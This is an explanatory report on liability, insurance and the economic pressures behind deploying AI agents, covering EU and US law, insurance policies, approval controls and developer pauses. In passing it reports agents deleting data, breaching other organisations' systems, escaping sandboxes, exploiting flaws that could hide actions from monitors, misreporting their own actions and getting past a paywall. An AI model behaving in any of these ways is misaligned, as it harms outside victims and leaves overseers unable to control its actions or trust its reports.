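If the retailer pays the supplier, it will want to recover the money from the developer. Standard AI contracts usually cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees and include no performance guarantees, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Under such a cap, the retailer could recover at most $40,000 and would bear the other $360,000.

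A company that suffers a loss from a vendor's AI agent may recover little from the vendor. The law firm Honigman explains in *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* that vendors typically promise to cover intellectual property claims, and may exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The promise is worth little if the vendor can't pay and its own insurance excludes AI. Honigman advises customers to demand proof that the vendor's insurance covers AI losses, and to negotiate an exception for claims by outsiders. A large retailer may have the bargaining power to get one.

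The cap doesn't bind the supplier because it never signed the contract. The supplier can sue the developer directly for the full $400,000, but it must then prove that the developer, a company it has never dealt with, was negligent.

Consumers can face similar terms. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

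### Europe's new rules protect people, not companies

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness. It treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, even if it rents the underlying model. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

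The supplier still couldn't claim under the directive. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that only natural persons can claim, and ActuIA adds that purely financial losses are excluded. The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. If the agent had also erased a warehouse worker's family photographs, the worker might have a claim against the developer.

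The worker would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after deployment. They can also order the developer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. Developers can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if their own update caused it. These rules address the two biggest problems of proof with agents, which are that their behaviour changes and that the defendant holds the logs.

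The directive applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial update after that date may bring an older product within the directive's scope, which could matter for agents because developers update them often. By June, only Hungary had adopted a national law implementing the directive, and ten other member states had published drafts. The directive probably won't help people harmed by a test that involves only an unreleased model, because that model isn't on the market.

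In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs these claims (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent agent incidents have revived the debate over liability, including for harm during testing. EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring the rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the UK, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October to extend strict product liability to software and AI, and expects to report in late 2027.

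### American law and the count of lawsuits

In the US, the supplier would mainly rely on state contract and negligence law. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the law doesn't solve the supplier's hardest problem.

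Vendors can also face claims for work their software does on a customer's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a recruitment software company as an agent of the employers that had rejected him. The ruling did not decide whether the company had discriminated.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September over incidents involving its models. Mawson quotes him as saying that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models, including attacks during testing, "can and should be held legally accountable".

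The most widely quoted lawsuit figures come from *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report by Hill and Pocock for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Gallagher Re produced it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance. According to Risk & Insurance, the report found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Annual filings grew 978% from 2021 to 2025, and the last two year-on-year increases were 59% and then 137%.

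We can learn little about agents from these figures, because they count a publisher suing over training data the same as a company whose database an agent deleted. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims, which the report links to privacy violations and misuse of personal data, 10.2%. The growth is also measured from a year when few people used generative AI. Courts are handling more AI cases, but this growth is not evidence that victims of agents are winning compensation.

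### Which insurance policy might pay

Most insurance cover for agents is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI by name. Trout and colleagues find that existing cyber, professional and general liability policies cover most of this risk, but that insurers haven't priced it. The retailer might hold several of the following policies.

| Policy | Would it cover the retailer's liability? |
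|---|---|
| Cyber | Uncertain. It usually requires a security event, and the retailer suffered no attack. |
| Technology errors and omissions | Probably not. It is for companies that supply technology, and the retailer only uses it. |
| Commercial general liability | Probably not. It mainly covers injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, and may now exclude generative AI. |
| Dedicated AI liability | Probably, if it covers agent failures and the retailer met its conditions. |

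Cyber insurance is the most contested type of cover. Insurers designed it for losses caused by intruders, but an agent can cause a loss using access its deployer gave it. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), the head of the AI insurer Armilla said that "the harder cases are where there is no conventional attacker". Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of PocketOS, where an agent deleted data using a valid token and the loss may not have triggered any cover.

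The supplier's cyber policy seems more likely to cover the loss, because the retailer's agent entered the supplier's system without permission. The supplier's insurer could pay the claim and then sue the retailer to recover the money. The same event could therefore count as a cyberattack under the supplier's policy but not under the retailer's.

### New exclusions and dedicated policies

Some insurers are ending silent cover by excluding AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* lists three such clauses. The main one, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader "absolute" exclusion for other liability policies, including those that protect company directors.

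In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company wants to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk. Her claim may be true of general liability, but cyber insurers are mostly clarifying existing policies rather than adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal. Even so, Infosecurity Magazine warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

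*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Among the pairs for which insurers' public materials supported a position, 53% were covered, 27% were unaddressed or unclear, and 20% were excluded. The paper calls the 53% an upper limit because it relied mainly on insurers' public statements rather than signed contracts or paid claims.

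Dedicated policies usually come with conditions. AIUC, the insurance company where Trout works, offers up to $50 million of cover on condition of an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Armilla offers up to $25 million. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before covering it, checks the customer's risk management against international standards, and refuses medical diagnosis and mental health applications. Munich Re has insured AI since 2018, but its main product backs a guarantee of a model's performance, which an agent could meet while still breaking into a supplier's system.

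### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers can quote a price without knowing the risk well, because a policy limit caps their loss on each customer. Suppose an insurer sells 200 policies covering AI agents, every claim costs $1 million, and two customers claim in the first year. Its best estimate is that each customer has a 1% chance of a claim per year, but two claims are statistically compatible with a chance between about 0.12% and 3.6%. The annual premium needed just to cover claims could therefore be between about $1,200 and $36,000.

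*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes estimating losses from records of what an agent does, along with where it works and what its customers stand to lose. An insurer could then charge more for an agent that often tries to exceed its permissions, even if it has never caused a claim. This seems more useful than waiting for claims, but a log of ordinary work may not include the rare action that causes the largest loss.

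Insurers also need access to test the models. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports the broker's concern that insurers without independent access will charge all customers extra for the uncertainty, including careful ones. Even with better tests, one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake. Some insurers exclude such events, so a company can be left without cover when the same failure harms many others.

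Available data can therefore support policies with low limits and strict conditions, but not a reliable price for rare or shared failures.

Premiums could still make deployers more careful. Trout and colleagues point to US insurers who founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the dangers of electricity, and to a project that used pooled malpractice claims to make medical practice safer. An insurer could similarly offer the retailer a lower premium if the retailer's agent can't search old email.

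It is unclear whether premiums have had this effect on companies that use agents. Silent cover can't have much effect, because insurers that don't price the risk charge careful and careless deployers the same. Dedicated policies could have more, but most are less than two years old and Honigman describes uptake as limited. Insurers may also misjudge their customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, though, only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. To measure the effect, insurers could publish what access their customers' agents had before and after the customers bought cover, and the same data for similar companies that didn't buy it.

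## Why agents are deployed while incidents continue

Suppose an agent saves its owner $300,000 a year. Its incidents cost the owner an expected $50,000 a year and cost outsiders $400,000. The outsiders recover 20% of their losses, or $80,000, from the owner. The owner's annual gain is:

$300,000 − $50,000 − $80,000 = $170,000

The agent saves its owner $300,000 a year but does $450,000 of damage, of which outsiders bear $320,000. The owner therefore gains $170,000 a year, even though society as a whole loses $150,000.

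The owner gains less as outsiders recover more of their losses. The gain falls to zero when they recover 62.5%, and above that share the owner would do better to switch the agent off.

The owner could also keep the agent and add a control. Suppose having a person approve the riskier actions would prevent 80% of all losses but reduce the savings by $120,000.

| Share that outsiders recover | Owner's gain without approvals | Owner's gain with approvals |
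|---|---|---|
| 0% | $250,000 | $170,000 |
| 20% | $170,000 | $154,000 |
| 25% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| 62.5% | $0 | $120,000 |
| 100% | −$150,000 | $90,000 |

With approvals, society gains $90,000 a year instead of losing $150,000, regardless of what share of their losses outsiders recover. But if outsiders recover only 20%, the owner earns $16,000 a year more without approvals. The owner earns more with approvals only when the share exceeds 25%. A modest increase in recovery could therefore persuade owners to add controls, while it would take a much larger one to persuade them to give up agents. A cheaper control would also persuade owners to add it. At 20% recovery, the owner would pay up to $104,000 a year for one that worked as well as approvals.

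Deploying an agent can be worthwhile even if incidents continue. If outsiders lost $100,000 a year instead of $400,000, society would gain $150,000 from the agent even without approvals.

Few owners could fill in these numbers for their own agents. In a September 2026 survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Middle East, only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance (IBM, *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite*).

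### Adoption ahead of returns

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion said their companies were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit was 37%, about the same as a year earlier, yet 60% expected their organisation to invest more in the coming year. The profit question covered every kind of AI, so the answers can't show whether agents are worth their cost. They do suggest that many companies are less sure of their savings than the owner in the example.

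One reason to keep using agents despite incidents is that the gains may come late. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they each merged per month, and gave them a year to do it. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and found that the company reached the target only in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

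AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they attributed a rise of about 46% to AI. Most of that rise came with accumulated use, so a company that waits until its controls are ready may delay the benefit. The company they studied paid for AI tools without usage limits, and the researchers consider its results an upper bound rather than typical.

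Companies also keep deploying agents because of pressure from their chief executives and competitors. In a June survey of 2,000 technology executives by IBM (2026), 80% said their chief executive was driving an AI transformation, and 77% said adoption was already outpacing governance. In IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), 71% of the executives in charge of AI believed their organisations risked falling behind competitors.

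Ignorance of the danger is a weaker explanation for continued deployment. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Workato in which almost two-thirds of IT executives expected an agent in their own environment to cause a public security or compliance incident within 18 months.

The benefits and problems of an agent also fall on different departments within a company. A sales team that deploys an agent saves time, while the IT department has to fix the problems it causes. In IBM's June survey, two-thirds of the executives said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control, and 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track. In the September survey, almost every organisation had assigned AI risk to its board, but respondents differed on which role was responsible for the harm agents caused. The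 most common answer, the head of IT or technology, came from only 17% of them.

### Governance that doesn't scale

In IBM's September survey, 75% of executives expected agents to have some autonomy over decisions by 2027, but only 37% said their governance could scale with agents. When their organisations wanted to deploy AI faster than governance allowed, 56% went ahead within agreed risk limits and 33% waited.

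Deploying agents within limits can be sensible if the organisation can enforce those limits, and it resembles the staged expansion that the six cyber agencies recommended in May. Cross cites a survey by the vendor Salt Security in which only 17.5% of organisations could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly in live use.

Eight in ten executives surveyed said an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations said they had changed their AI governance policy in response. Only 35% of respondents had agents in live use, so many of these incidents can't have involved them. Some incidents may have needed a technical repair rather than a new policy.

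IBM's June survey suggests that better controls and wider deployment can go together. Organisations that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than others and ran 16 times as many agents as those that relied on manual governance. If both comparisons are with the same group, organisations with built-in controls had about one-twentieth as many incidents per agent. That difference is too large for controls alone to explain. The organisations probably also differed in what they counted as an agent and in what their agents did. IBM sells AI governance products, so it benefits from this conclusion.

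### Why approvals and narrow permissions go first

Many controls cost money, but approvals use up the time an agent is supposed to save. Suppose an agent saves a clerk three hours a day but asks for her approval 90 times. If she spends two minutes checking each request, she loses all three hours. If she clicks "approve" after ten seconds each time, she loses only 15 minutes but hardly checks anything.

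Approvals also require a person to stay at the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users of its coding agent couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent asked permission for every file change and command.

Narrow permissions have a different drawback, which is that someone has to work out what each task needs and update the settings whenever the task changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes confining the agent to a sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Users notice at once when an agent has too little access, because it stops and waits, but too much access usually causes no trouble until an incident, as with PocketOS's token.

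Many users therefore remove these controls themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and users approved 97% of the requests they saw. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that people pay attention when they have fewer, more important decisions to make.

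The high approval rate doesn't show carelessness by itself, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of the text of one approval request. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

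In August 2026, Anthropic made that classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The agent now acts without asking unless the classifier blocks it. Anthropic says business customers using this mode ship about 25% more pull requests, although the teams that chose it may already have differed from other teams.

Anthropic announced the new default a week after disclosing three break-ins by its models. The experiment suggests that the change did not sacrifice safety for speed, because the old safeguard was weak and the new one works better and takes less effort. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. The classifier also missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and it has more chances to miss one when an agent runs unattended overnight. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes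 to live systems themselves.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents by interrupting them instead of approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often. Interruption works for a slow mistake, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it couldn't have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

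Code review came under similar pressure at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. As a result, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review. Human reviewers also approved pull requests without comment more often.

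The company's target was based on merged pull requests, so the extra output counted towards it and the thinner review did not count against it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the study by He and colleagues had no data on security incidents or on how hard the new code will be to maintain.

Thorough review of AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

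Controls still stop or slow AI-driven action at some organizations. In IBM's November survey, 75% of chief AI officers complained that governance, risk or compliance work delayed such action.

### Competition between developers

Developers earn more revenue when customers give agents more work, and outsiders bear part of the harm. Companies also fear that if they are cautious, they will lose customers to faster competitors.

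In December 2025, competition led OpenAI to delay an agent product because it needed the staff elsewhere. After Google's Gemini 3 beat GPT-5 on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and ordered staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Artificial Ignorance's newsletter *AI Roundup 147* reports that OpenAI put other projects on hold, including shopping agents.

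The same newsletter put Anthropic's annualised revenue on track for $10 billion, more than ten times its 2024 figure. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, citing one unnamed source. When revenue is growing this fast, any delay is expensive, particularly for a company that needs investors to pay for its next model.

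Safety work competes with other work for computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power the models use, according to *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, an article in the Russian magazine Профиль. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for training or for serving customers.

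Competition can also reward safety if customers can see the difference. In its August announcement, Anthropic published an independent test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the new classifier, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's comparable mode. Anthropic commissioned the test and chose to publish it, and OpenAI had since updated its product. Even so, a developer that loses such a comparison has a commercial reason to improve. No public comparison shows how often developers' own tests harm outsiders, so competition gives developers little reason to prevent such harm.

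Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't seem to be enough to make developers stop building it. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public warning, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research there, agreed with him. Hindustan Times quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while saying that Anthropic "is trying its best". A common argument for staying is that a careful developer does more good at the frontier than outside it. Each company can make this argument about itself, so the argument gives none of them a reason to slow down first.

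### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI's record in 2026 is more mixed than Hindustan Times suggests when it writes that AI companies routinely call for slower development but never seem to follow through.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, August | Two weeks | Training resumed with wider monitoring |
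| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, September | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks and improves as a result. In August, OpenAI said it had slowed down because its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the restart date as 28 August.

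The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

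The pause therefore led to repairs, but OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

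OpenAI was protecting itself as well as outsiders when it paused, because its agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure in the summer. The damage to OpenAI corresponds to the $50,000 that the owner loses directly in the opening example. A developer has less reason to pause when all the damage falls on somebody else.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was commercially harder, because OpenAI gave up a finished product shortly before its developer conference. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model overstepped and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Customers would have noticed these faults, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve the model. OpenAI kept roughly the same standard for GPT-6.2 Astra, which did no better than GPT-6 Astra on most tests for overstepping.

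Anthropic also acted quickly when it halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, but the halt affected tests rather than products. Two weeks later, the company announced that its coding agent would ask customers for fewer approvals.

Controls that remain after a pause can still be loosened. OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use after it misbehaved, then brought it back with limited access. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the first version of the new controls was deliberately conservative and that OpenAI has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Some of those interruptions were probably pointless, but the adjustment could also be the first step in gradually giving up safety for convenience. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the controls no longer block.

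### Public calls to slow down

In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined calls for slower AI development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

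Admitting outside evaluators is the easiest of the three steps because a company can do it without falling behind. METR and Redwood's pilot review shows that outside evaluators can find serious weaknesses. Coordinating on pace is harder because each company would gain by continuing while the others waited. OpenAI decided on all the pauses in the table itself, and none depended on a rival stopping too.

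Hindustan Times is therefore right about a shared slowdown but too harsh about individual pauses. Companies stopped work within days of their own incidents, though only for a few weeks at most. The calls to slow down led to promises of outside scrutiny, but new models and more autonomous products continued to appear. By late October, Mint reports, companies were still racing to build agents that need less oversight, and Anthropic had just disclosed that a Claude agent had got past a paywall to obtain voter statistics from the US state of Georgia.

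### What governments stand to lose

Governments face a similar trade-off. A country that slows its own developers may lose tax revenue, jobs and military advantage, while its citizens remain exposed to agents built elsewhere. This is the usual argument against the US slowing down unless China does too, and the same reasoning applies in China.

The argument is strongest against a general slowdown and much weaker against rules that place little burden on developers, such as a duty to tell victims. A US company would be unlikely to lose its lead over a Chinese one because it had to tell an organisation that its agent had entered the organisation's servers.

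Countries without a leading developer have less to lose from regulation. In September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister called for international standards, mandatory tests before release, and a legal ban on systems that fail the tests. Hindustan Times describes their call as an international declaration, so it puts pressure on other governments but doesn't bind any developer.

Rules with a start date seem to influence companies before they take effect. In IBM's September survey, 41% of executives in the EU said they were investing in governance faster because of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which begin in December 2027. Another 35% said they were on schedule with their compliance plans. These executives were describing plans, and the EU has already postponed the duties once. Companies that expect another delay have less reason to prepare now.

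Government policy can also encourage adoption. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, governance is part of a plan to use more AI, and 61% of executives named the requirements of national AI strategies as the main reason they invest in governance.

### Why companies disclose incidents or keep quiet

A developer that discloses an incident takes the blame, while other developers get most of the benefit of the warning. Suppose disclosure would cost a developer $2 million in legal fees and lost sales, while hiding the incident and being found out later would cost it $5 million. Silence is then cheaper on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%. But a warning might save ten other developers $500,000 each, so silence could still be worse for developers as a group.

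This fits the Hugging Face case, where the victim had already gone public and OpenAI could hardly have hoped to keep the matter quiet.

This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because the company published its findings and told victims that had noticed nothing. Given its reputation for safety, Anthropic may have had more to gain from openness than other companies. OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier may also have made disclosure less damaging, because a second company with the same problem attracts less blame than the first.

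More disclosures followed OpenAI's. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists Meta's announcement on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's systems during a test, and AISI's report on the same day. OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for others to be open, or it may simply have prompted them to search their logs. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted its own search. Both effects are useful to the public and depended on OpenAI speaking up.

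In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health statistics. Cross reports that OpenAI told the government only on 10 September, after which the prime minister publicly rebuked the company and OpenAI apologised. The rebuke was for the delay as well as the breach, so it gave companies a reason to disclose sooner. But if politicians punish prompt and late disclosures equally, companies will learn to disclose as little as possible.

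By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. It has publicly described far fewer incidents in detail. Private notices let victims check their systems, but they don't warn other developers that their agents could escape through the same kind of package store. A shared report that left out the victim's name would give that warning without exposing the victim to publicity. Developers would be more willing to write such reports if there were a real risk of someone else revealing the incident first.
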